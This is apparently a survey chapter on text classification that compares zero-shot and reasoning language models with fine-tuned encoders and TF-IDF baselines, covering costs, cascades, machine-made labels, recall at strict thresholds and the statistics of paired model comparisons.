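The broadest test of current zero-shot classifiers compared them with fine-tuned models rather than word counts. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the model in each of 24 recent language-processing papers with Jev, a commercial "typed decision model". Jev takes a text and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Šuppa and Kopčan wrote the questions from each paper's definitions and kept its test data and scoring method wherever they could.

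With no labels, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a score up to half a point lower as a match. The published method had learned from the paper's labels on 38 of the test sets. Jev matched or beat it on only four of those, and on all eight of the others.

| Task | Measure | Jev, zero-shot | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | area under the ROC curve | 96.9 | 86.6 |
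| Topic of a scientific paper, 53 classes | accuracy | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | accuracy | 76.8 | 92.4 |
| Stance of a tweet | macro-F1 | 60.7 | 81.2 |
| Essay scores | agreement with human scores | 20.6 | 69.1 |

Jev did well where the meaning of a label was clear from its name. For most of the test sets on which it fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan blame annotation rules that the label names don't convey. In one hate-speech collection, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. Decision models from three other suppliers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, had mostly similar results.

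The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A language model drafted the list of causes, and one of the two researchers checked it. Adding the rules to the questions raised scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points from fully rewriting the questions with the help of labels. Unstated rules are probably part of the problem, but labels also supply information that is hard to write down.

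Šuppa and Kopčan then tested approaches that used 500 training labels plus a validation set, and measured how much of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the published method each approach closed.

| Use of the 500 labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an encoder | 59% |
| Rewriting Jev's questions and fitting logistic regression to the answers | 72% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B | 97% |

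A fine-tuned language model did best here, as in Sada and colleagues' tests on AG News and 20 Newsgroups. This experiment had no TF-IDF baseline, so it doesn't show how word counts would have done with 500 labels. Still, the results suggest that a weak zero-shot score is poor evidence against language models in general. Often the model lacks information about the labels, and a few hundred examples can supply most of it.

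### Sending only the hard cases to a language model

Sada and colleagues' cascade passes a document to the 27B model when Naive Bayes's highest class probability is below a threshold. Naive Bayes probabilities are usually too extreme, but the cascade can still work if predictions with lower probabilities are more often wrong.

| | Naive Bayes alone | Language model alone | Cascade | Share sent to the language model |
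|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 43% |
| AG News | 85.6% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 24% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 71.8% | 71.4% | no gain | – |

On AG News, the cascade would cut the average time per document from 13.6 seconds to about 3.3. Its accuracy was slightly higher than the language model's, but the difference is only four documents if the test used the same 500 items. Sada and colleagues also appear to have chosen the threshold from results on the test documents, which favours the cascade.

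A decision model can also leave items unclassified when its confidence is low. On three of the test sets where Jev trailed the published method, it usually matched that method's accuracy by classifying only 41% to 87% of the items. This helps only if a person or another method can classify the remaining items, which are likely to be harder than average.

### Using a language model to make the labels

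A language model can also label training documents for a smaller classifier, which then runs cheaply on its own. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) tested this with four pretrained models. Training on 1,497 human labels gave a mean F1 about three points higher than training on the same number of machine labels. With 11,451 machine labels, the gap fell to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The language model cost less than $0.70 for the whole process.

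Machine labels did better in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which trained four encoders to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 training labels, labels from the better of two language models worked as well as human labels or slightly better. With 24,774 machine labels, three of the four encoders had a higher macro-F1 than with the smaller human-labelled set, at about a tenth of the cost.

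Neither experiment trained a word-count classifier, but the same approach would work for one. It would give researchers a TF-IDF baseline even for a task with no human training labels. They would still need human labels for the test set, because otherwise a classifier could score well by copying the language model's mistakes.

### Comparing costs

Speed comparisons usually leave out the cost of labelling. For a trained classifier, that cost comes first and each additional document is almost free. For a prompted model, the total grows with every document:

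total cost = labels × cost per label + documents × cost per document

If a linear classifier needs 2,000 training labels at $0.10 each, the labels cost $200. Jev's median price in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per 1,000 items, so $200 would pay for about four million classifications. Below that volume, Jev would be cheaper even if the linear classifier cost nothing to run. If the labels already exist, the linear classifier is cheaper from the first document.

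Language models vary widely in price and speed. Qwen3.6-27B took 13.6 seconds per document, so it would need 157 days to classify a million documents one at a time, while Naive Bayes would need about 30 seconds. Qwen3.6-27B spent much of that time writing out its reasoning before the answer, so the time per document also depends on whether the researchers let the model reason. Running many requests at once would shorten the wait but would reduce the computation per document much less.

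## 2025 and 2026: reasoning models, accuracy and the choice of opponent

To credit a gain to reasoning, a researcher has to compare the same model's answers with and without written steps. Deciding whether the model is worth running also requires comparing it with a tuned word-count classifier and a fine-tuned encoder. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| System | Accuracy | Reasoning model's lead | What the comparison measures |
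|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, prompted | 90% | – | – |
| The same model, answering directly | 89% | 1 point | What the written steps add |
| Naive Bayes, raw counts, α = 1 | 78% | 12 points | The lead over an untuned baseline |
| Linear SVM, TF-IDF, tuned C | 88% | 2 points | The lead over a well-built word-count classifier |
| Encoder, fine-tuned | 91% | −1 point | Whether a smaller pretrained model does as well with labels |

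A paper that tested only the reasoning model and Naive Bayes could truthfully report a 12-point lead. Ten of those points would come from the weakness of default Naive Bayes, one from the language model and one from its reasoning. The paper could not conclude that reasoning helps, because the same model would have led by 11 points without reasoning.

In real comparisons too, the size of the lead depends on the baseline. On validation data, Górski and colleagues' encoder leads logistic regression by 4 points of macro-F1 and Complement Naive Bayes by 19. Tuning the baselines reduces this dependence but does not remove it. In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), BERT's F1 of 89.3 is 2.4 points above a tuned SVM's and 4.4 above a tuned Naive Bayes classifier's. The choice of encoder also matters. RoBERTa scored 86.5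 on the same documents, slightly below the SVM.

### Seven ways to prompt for a label

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven prompting strategies on nine language models. Its five datasets cover news topics (AG News), question types (TREC), film-review sentiment, irony in tweets and sarcasm in tweets. The table shows the average change in macro-F1, in points, across the five larger models. The last column gives GPT-5.2's token use as a multiple of its use for direct answers.

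| Strategy | What the model does | Topics, questions, sentiment | Irony, sarcasm | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step, then answers | +0.5 | +0.4 | 2× |
| Self-consistency | Writes several chains and takes a majority vote | +0.9 | +1.3 | 13× |
| Bagging of cues | Makes several predictions from separate clues and combines them | +0.8 | +0.2 | 4× |
| Long chain of thought | Reasons at greater length | +0.6 | +3.8 | 4× |
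| Graph of thoughts | Branches, revisits and merges lines of reasoning | −1.0 | +1.4 | 18× |
| Tree of thoughts | Explores branches and keeps the best-scoring one | −7.0 | +1.0 | 17× |

Guo and colleagues say that chain of thought and self-consistency typically add 1 to 3 points on larger models, but the average gains are at or below the bottom of that range. Nearly all of the gain from plain chain of thought comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which improved by 3.6 points on average. The other four models lost 0.3 points on average.

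The more elaborate methods sometimes made classification much worse. Tree of thoughts lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's macro-F1 on AG News from 81.5 to 65.4. In one example, the label for a story about an Indian state setting up wireless internet kiosks changed from science and technology, which was correct, to world news. Reasoning corrected other mistakes. GPT and Qwen models missed some ironic tweets when they answered directly, and chain of thought corrected this for "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers."

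Guo and colleagues also report that many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Some of these multiples are probably too high. The paper's efficiency scores imply that Kimi-K2 used at most about 13 tokens per AG News article for a direct answer, although the articles average 37 words. The count for that model apparently leaves out the article itself, so it understates how many tokens a direct answer used.

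Several of the largest gains came from small models whose direct answers were very poor. Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 on sarcastic tweets rose from 32 to 68 with tree of thoughts, but its direct answers were right only 32% of the time. Giving every tweet the more common of the two labels would have been right at least 50% of the time. Much of the improvement may have come from correcting a strong bias towards one label.

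A few examples in the prompt can also replace reasoning. With no examples, chain of thought raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 on AG News from 78.3 to 83.9. With four examples, the model scored 86.0 when answering directly and 85.0 with chain of thought. On ironic tweets, however, adding examples increased GPT-5.2's gain from reasoning, from 0.1 points to 2.5.

The benchmark includes no classical baseline and no fine-tuned encoder. Its highest zero-shot accuracy on AG News is 88.7%, while the Complement Naive Bayes classifier in the previous section scored 89.1% after training on 10,000 labels. The test articles differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it suggests that for news topics, someone who already has labels should try a word-count classifier before paying for reasoning. Sada and colleagues' results support this, since their reasoning-tuned 397B model scored below Naive Bayes on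 both topic collections.

### Direct answers that already contain reasoning

A model told to give only its answer may still write out its reasoning first. If it does, the "direct" score already includes some of the benefit of reasoning, and the measured gain from reasoning is too small.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They obtained direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give its final answer without working. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

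Across 29 open-weight models, 43% of requested answers on two mathematics benchmarks were longer than 16 tokens, as were 32% on a set of logic and language tasks. Most of the long mathematics answers contained a step of reasoning, while the short answers almost never did.

The commercial model Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the competition mathematics questions, even with its reasoning mode off. Chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. A simple correction accounts for most of the difference. If long answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

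gain over requested answers ≈ gain over forced answers × (1 − share of long answers)

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 16.0 × 0.21 = 3.4 points.

In about one in five pairs of models, switching from one kind of direct answer to the other also reversed which model gained more. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answers.

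These experiments used mathematics, logic and question answering, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to text classification, but the problem itself probably does. Guo and colleagues' results imply that, when asked for a label alone, Gemini-2.5-Flash used about 370 tokens per TREC question and GPT-5.2 about 105, although the questions average fewer than eight words. Gemini was probably already reasoning without a chain-of-thought prompt, which could help explain why adding one lowered its macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average.

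A researcher can check for this by counting output tokens, since a label needs only a few. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) uses stricter tests, including whether the model's thinking section is empty and whether the text before the answer contains explicit inference. The two prompts should differ as little as possible. *Large Decision Models* (2026) does this well by changing only the last sentence, which asks for either a one-letter code without explanation or step-by-step reasoning followed by the code.

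Forcing a direct answer has its own drawbacks. Some models behave oddly when another program starts their reply, and a company that plans only to ask for a label needs to know how the model performs when asked. The best choice depends on the claim, since forcing an answer comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning, while requesting one measures what the user would gain by changing the prompt.

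### Higher accuracy, lower recall

Accuracy can rise while a classifier becomes less useful at the threshold its owner needs. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks: detecting unsafe prompts and responses, and detecting hallucinations (answers that a supplied document does not support). They measured recall with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of negative items, because false alarms block legitimate users or trigger needless corrections.

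| Model and task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot, safety | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| QwQ-32B, zero-shot, safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned, hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, zero-shot, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
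| K2-Think, zero-shot, hallucination | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

In the paper's main example, shown in the first row, reasoning raised the fine-tuned safety classifier's accuracy by 3.7 points but cut its recall at the strict threshold by almost two-thirds. At a false-positive rate of 5%, recall was still lower with reasoning (46.0%) than without it (62.6%).

The second row makes that accuracy gain less impressive. The original Llama model, answering directly without fine-tuning, was right 80.0% of the time, and reasoning barely beat it. Reasoning had a larger lead over the fine-tuned model's direct answers, but fine-tuning had lowered their accuracy by three points, possibly because the training examples included written reasoning.

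### Why confident mistakes are costly

Measuring recall at a chosen false-positive rate requires a score for each document. Chegini and colleagues obtained one by writing the opening of the answer for the model, up to the point where the label belongs, and reading the probabilities of the two possible labels as the next token. Dividing by their sum gives the score:

score = P("Unsafe") / (P("Unsafe") + P("Safe"))

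If the model gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "Safe" 0.63, the score is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30. In the reasoning condition, the model finished reasoning, and the program then added the same opening and read the probabilities of the same two words.

Reasoning pushed most of these scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one case, the model's estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote out its reasons. Without reasoning, scores were more moderate and mistakes tended to have lower confidence.

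Extreme scores do not lower recall by themselves, because stretching all the scores towards 0 and 1 would keep the documents in the same order. Recall falls if some misclassified documents are among the highest scores. An invented example with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe messages shows how recall can fall this way while accuracy improves.

| Score | Safe, direct | Unsafe, direct | Safe, reasoning | Unsafe, reasoning |
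|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 10 | 400 | 80 | 750 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 190 | 350 | 40 | 50 |
| Below 0.5 | 800 | 250 | 880 | 200 |

At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 77.5% for direct answers and 84% with reasoning. At a 1% false-positive rate, which allows ten false alarms, the direct classifier can use a threshold of 0.95 and catch 400 unsafe messages. With reasoning, the threshold has to exclude 70 of the 80 safe messages in the top group. If the order within that group is random, it also excludes about seven-eighths of the unsafe messages in the group, and recall drops to about 9%.

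The effect varies by dataset. On CovidQA, a hallucination test set, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% false-alarm limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, the model already made few false alarms on that dataset. Chegini and colleagues write that recall at 1% is consistently lower with reasoning, which is true of most of their averages but not of every dataset. Some individual figures are also imprecise. The safety dataset XSTest appears to contain about 370 safe responses, so the limit allows only three false alarms.

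Averaging the two scores for each document often recovered the lost recall. On CovidQA, the average reached 79.2%, better than either method alone. But for Qwen2.5-32B on the safety task, averaging gave a recall of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for direct answers. Averaging also requires running the model both ways.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A simpler way to get a score is to prompt the model to output a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on the nine safety datasets.

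| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score from label probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence gave a recall of zero on five of the nine datasets. Stated confidence and label probabilities mostly ranked documents in a similar order, but models state only a few different confidence values, which produces far more ties. If 3% of safe messages and 40% of unsafe ones receive the highest value, a threshold has to flag all of these messages or none, so keeping false alarms below 1% means flagging nothing.

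The prompt also made a large difference to recall in this experiment. QwQ-32B's label probabilities after reasoning gave a recall of 8.1% with the ordinary prompt and 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a confidence value.

Decision models such as Jev return probabilities directly, so researchers don't have to extract a score from generated text. They can set thresholds on validation data as they would for logistic regression. Chegini and colleagues included no linear classifier or encoder, so their study can't show whether a method that uses less compute would have had better recall at 1%.

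### How the 30-shot result was chosen

Adding examples to a prompt gives the researcher another setting to tune. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and two OpenAI models to sort Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. The table gives F1 weighted by class size for seven numbers of examples.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
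|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 83.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a score of 91.4 for DeepSeek-R1, which it reached with 30 examples. Huang and Wang describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, and they identify the best number of examples from the test scores. They drew one random set of examples for each number and ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes answers vary between runs. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore have scored highest with 30 examples partly because that particular set was helpful or the run was lucky.

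The test set has about 551 reviews, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If seven settings were equally good and their scores varied independently by that much, the best would still typically score about two points above the average. Random examples and random answers would add to the spread.

DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4o by 9.6 points with 30 examples, trails it by 1.1 with 40 and leads by 0.2 with 50. It leads in six of the seven settings and averages 84.0 across all of them, against 79.1 for GPT-4o. There is reasonably good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was the better model on this task, but weak evidence that a new user would get an F1 of 91.

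The abstract also claims an eightfold improvement in few-shot efficiency, because DeepSeek-R1 reached 99.3% accuracy on film reviews with five examples and GPT-4o needed 40. That accuracy means three mistakes in a test set of about 435 reviews, and GPT-4o-mini's best result had four. Differences this small can't show how many examples each model needs.

A better procedure would have set aside part of the roughly 1,290 Amazon training reviews for validation. The researcher would try several random sets of examples at each size, pick the size with the best average validation score, and run only that size on the test set. Trying 20 prompts on the test set and reporting the best is the same mistake as choosing C on the test set.

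The study also leaves the cause of the lead unclear. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The prompt asked both models for an explanation, but the required format put the label first, so GPT-4o's explanation could not influence its label.

Huang and Wang had enough labelled reviews to train a TF-IDF classifier but did not report one. Of the 551 test reviews, 339 were strongly positive, so a baseline that gave every review that label would be 61.5% accurate. Three of the four smaller DeepSeek-R1 models scored below that when given no examples.

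### Missing answers, repeated runs and model versions

Unlike a linear classifier, which always returns a label, a language model can return text that the scoring program can't match to any class, and how these answers are scored can change the result. One Qwen model in Ariel and colleagues' study left out the required answer box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct answers to school mathematics questions. Strict scoring would have marked all of these wrong. The researchers scored that model with a more lenient program that also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. When people checked a sample of answers that only the lenient program had accepted, they agreed with its scoring 98.1% of the time.

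Token limits create missing answers too, especially for reasoning models, which write the label last. If a limit cuts off 10% of a model's answers and 90% of the others are correct, its accuracy is 81% with missing answers counted as errors and 90% with them excluded. The system as tested is therefore 81% accurate, though a higher limit might raise that to about 90%. A paper should report the number of missing answers so that readers can calculate both accuracies.

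Guo and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per call for most strategies and 2,048 for long chain of thought, but do not report how many answers hit the limit or failed to match a label. They attribute the losses from tree of thoughts to errors that spread through the branches. Answers without a valid label could be another cause.

They also say that they ran every configuration five times at a temperature of 0.9. But for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the reported standard deviation for both tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts is exactly zero on all five datasets. Identical scores across five runs on every dataset would be surprising, and a single run seems more likely. Papers should give the number of completed runs for each row of a table, since a standard deviation from one run can't show variation.

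Model names can be ambiguous too. The same paper uses "GPT-5" and "GPT-5.2" for one model, and it lists a September 2025 version of Kimi-K2 but links to the page for Kimi-K2.5. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Mortani Barbosa, Ferber and colleagues (2026) named the exact version of their main decision model, Jev 1.13.0, and ran their model comparison five times. That makes their test easier to repeat after the supplier updates the model.

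Researchers cannot always test the same model with and without reasoning. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had to use Gemini 3 Flash Preview because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not offer the minimal reasoning level. "Low reasoning" can also mean different amounts of computation, because some suppliers set a token limit and others offer levels such as low and high.

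### Labels that depend on several facts

Supporters of reasoning models can reply that topic and review sentiment classification are the wrong tests, because vocabulary is enough to predict most of the labels and written reasoning steps can add little. Reasoning should help more when the label follows from a set of rules, or when the classifier has to find several facts and combine them. Word counts are a poor guide to whether a financial answer agrees with a company report, for example, because a model may have to find two figures, calculate the change and compare it with the answer.

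Chegini and colleagues' hallucination results support this reply. The table gives QwQ-32B's accuracy on their six datasets.

| Dataset | Direct | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench, financial questions | 60.2% | 89.5% | +29.3 |
| DROP, reading with counting and arithmetic | 54.7% | 80.4% | +25.7 |
| CovidQA, questions about COVID-19 | 85.1% | 94.8% | +9.7 |
| HaluEval, general questions | 84.8% | 86.1% | +1.3 |
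| RAGTruth, answers from retrieved documents | 83.6% | 77.8% | −5.8 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical questions | 89.6% | 83.7% | −5.9 |

All three reasoning models in the study gained at least 22 points on both FinanceBench and DROP when each was compared with itself without reasoning. These gains are far larger than those in TextReasoningBench, but HaluEval dominates the weighted mean and hides them. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate remained low on both datasets. For QwQ-32B with reasoning, it was 15.8% on FinanceBench and 6.4% on DROP. At a 15% false-positive rate on FinanceBench, the model's recall was 92.0% with reasoning and 29.6% without.

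The model also has to be able to use the extra steps. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model without special training in reasoning, gained two points on FinanceBench and lost one on DROP. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which asked models to sort 1,500 astronomical alerts into five classes, found a similar pattern. Reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model, and among models that could use reasoning, the benefit grew with model size. The task includes images, so it is only indirect evidence about text.

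Questions that require several facts do not necessarily benefit from chain of thought. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, the median gain was only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia passages. A model may be able to find and join two stated facts without writing out the steps, but it often cannot do arithmetic that way.

There is less evidence on whether reasoning helps models apply written rules. Chegini and colleagues asked models whether a text was safe without giving them a policy that defined "safe", so the small accuracy gains they found provide little evidence on this question. Šuppa and Kopčan saw a small gain from adding annotation rules to their questions, but their decision model could not write out its reasoning. A direct test would give the same model the full annotation manual and compare its labels with reasoning, its labels without reasoning,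 and those of an encoder trained on labels that people had assigned using that manual.

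## 2026: testing every model on the same documents

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections gave the competing methods different test documents, labels or amounts of tuning. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev) scored eleven classifiers on the same 2,000 bug reports, released every prediction and audited its own data and code. The audit found several flaws, some of which had helped the older methods and others the language models.

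People who report a bug in the Eclipse software choose its severity from a list, and developers use that choice to decide what to look at first. The classifiers had to predict one of four levels (Critical, Major, Minor or Trivial) from the description alone. Kanatov and colleagues drew 5,000 reports for each level and left out those marked "normal", the default value for two-thirds of the collection. An earlier study found that about half of duplicate reports, which describe the same bug, had different severities, so the labels are noisy and no classifier is likely to come close to 100%.

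CodeBERT is an encoder pretrained on program code and text. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each ran twice, once with a zero-shot prompt and once after fine-tuning with QLoRA. QLoRA freezes the model's own weights and trains small added matrices with about 1% as many parameters.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall | Macro-F1 | 95% interval for macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
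| Naive Bayes, TF-IDF | 0.435 | 0.456 | 0.437 | 0.430 | 0.409 to 0.452 |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.491 | 0.488 | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.467 to 0.510 |
| Linear SVM, TF-IDF | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.462 to 0.505 |
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 0.491 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.483 | 0.461 to 0.504 |
| XGBoost, TF-IDF | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.476 | 0.454 to 0.498 |
| Ensemble, TF-IDF | 0.486 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.479 | 0.457 to 0.501 |
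| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.518 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.497 to 0.539 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.367 | 0.531 | 0.370 | 0.305 | 0.286 to 0.325 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, zero-shot | 0.374 | 0.535 | 0.377 | 0.321 | 0.300 to 0.342 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.527 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.504 to 0.548 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.485 | 0.463 to 0.506 |

Fine-tuned Llama beat Naive Bayes by 9.6 points of macro-F1 but logistic regression by only 3.7, so using Naive Bayes as the baseline makes Llama's advantage look more than twice as large. On the same laptop, Llama took 1.31 seconds per report, CodeBERT took 0.05 seconds, and the TF-IDF classifiers took less than 0.0003 seconds.

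### High precision from rarely using a label

Zero-shot Llama has a higher macro-precision than any TF-IDF classifier, but its macro-F1 is more than 12 points below the worst of them. It labelled about 108 reports Critical, about 80 of them correctly, but the test set contains 495 Critical reports, so it found only 16%. It correctly identified 21 of the 509 Trivial reports and used that label 31 times in all. It labelled 1,276 of the 2,000 reports Minor.

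Macro-precision gives those 31 Trivial predictions as much weight as the 1,276 Minor ones, so a model can score well by assigning most labels only when it is confident. If macro-F1 were computed with the alternative "F1 of averages" formula, zero-shot Llama would score 0.436 and nearly tie with Naive Bayes at 0.446.

### Equal accuracy, unequal macro-F1

CodeBERT and fine-tuned Qwen both have an accuracy of 51.8%, but CodeBERT's macro-F1 is 3.3 points higher. The per-class scores explain the difference.

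| | CodeBERT precision | CodeBERT recall | CodeBERT F1 | Qwen precision | Qwen recall | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.557 | 0.471 | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.691 | 0.596 |
| Major | 0.423 | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.484 | 0.335 | 0.396 |
| Minor | 0.454 | 0.511 | 0.481 | 0.495 | 0.214 | 0.299 |
| Trivial | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.827 | 0.650 |

The four classes are almost the same size, so accuracy is close to average recall, which is 0.517 for both models. In that average, Qwen's high recall on Trivial reports makes up for its low recall on Minor ones. But Qwen found the extra Trivial reports partly by overusing the label, which it gave to 279 Minor reports. The loss of precision cancelled the gain in recall, so Qwen's F1 for Trivial is no higher than CodeBERT's, and its F1 for Minor is 18 points lower.

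A team that mainly wants to catch Critical bugs might still prefer Qwen, which found 69% of them, compared with 47% for CodeBERT. Fine-tuned Llama had the best macro-F1 but found only 36%.

### The sampling error of one score

The 2,000 reports are a sample, and another 2,000 would give slightly different scores. For an accuracy p measured on n documents, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of fine-tuned Llama's accuracy is √(0.527 × 0.473/2,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±2.2 points. CodeBERT's accuracy is within that margin of Llama's.

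Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them, however, because both models classified the same reports. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the point with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap between two students who took the same exam is stronger evidence that one is better.

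For paired results, let b be the number of documents that only the first model classifies correctly and c the number that only the second does. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Fine-tuned Llama was right on 336 reports that CodeBERT got wrong, and CodeBERT was right on 318 that Llama got wrong, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.28 points. If the models had been tested on separate samples of 2,000 reports, it would have been 1.58 points, and matching the paired precision would have taken about 3,050 reports per model. Pairing often reduces the required sample by more than this. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of language models and found that unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever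 practicable, since it requires nothing extra.

### The paired bootstrap

Macro-F1 is not an average over documents, so these formulas do not apply to it. The paired bootstrap estimates its uncertainty by repeated resampling:

1. Draw 2,000 reports at random from the 2,000 test reports, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both models' macro-F1 on that draw and take the difference.
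3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 95% form the interval.

Kanatov and colleagues calculated p-values by doubling the share of differences on the less common side of zero. If 100 of the 10,000 differences were negative and the rest positive, p would be 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

Fine-tuned Llama leads CodeBERT by 0.007, with an interval from −0.017 to +0.032, so the data do not show which is better. CodeBERT leads fine-tuned Qwen by 0.033, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.058, which excludes zero.

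### McNemar's test by hand

McNemar's test compares two models' accuracy using only the documents that exactly one of them classifies correctly. The published figures imply the following counts for fine-tuned Llama and CodeBERT.

| | CodeBERT right | CodeBERT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama right | 718 | 336 |
| Llama wrong | 318 | 628 |

The 1,346 reports that both models got right or both got wrong do not favour either. If the models were equally accurate, each of the other 654 would be like a coin toss, and Llama would win about 327. The test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one:

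z = (|b − c| − 1) / √(b + c)

Here z = (18 − 1)/√654 = 17/25.6 = 0.66, and the normal distribution gives p = 0.51. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

Llama was right and the TF-IDF ensemble wrong on 448 reports, while the reverse was true on 366. This gives z = 81/√814 = 81/28.5 = 2.84 and p = 0.0045, so chance would rarely produce a split this uneven.

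The formula is an approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when fewer than 25 documents separate the models:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c)

The sum runs from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c, and C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from b + c. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini alone was right on 17 cases and Grok alone on 6. The chance of six or fewer heads in 23 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0173, and doubling it gives p = 0.035. *Lost in the Request* (2026) prefers the exact test to the bootstrap for such small counts, because resampling can make a few results in the same direction look like a stable difference.

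McNemar's test and the bootstrap can also disagree without either being wrong, because McNemar's test compares accuracy and the bootstrap here compares macro-F1. Of the documents that only one of fine-tuned Qwen and CodeBERT classified correctly, one model got 333 right and the other 332. McNemar's test therefore finds no detectable difference in accuracy, while the bootstrap finds a difference in macro-F1.

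### Correcting for ten comparisons

If all the models were equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40). Kanatov and colleagues limited themselves to ten planned comparisons and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next smallest by 9, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it, or higher than 1.

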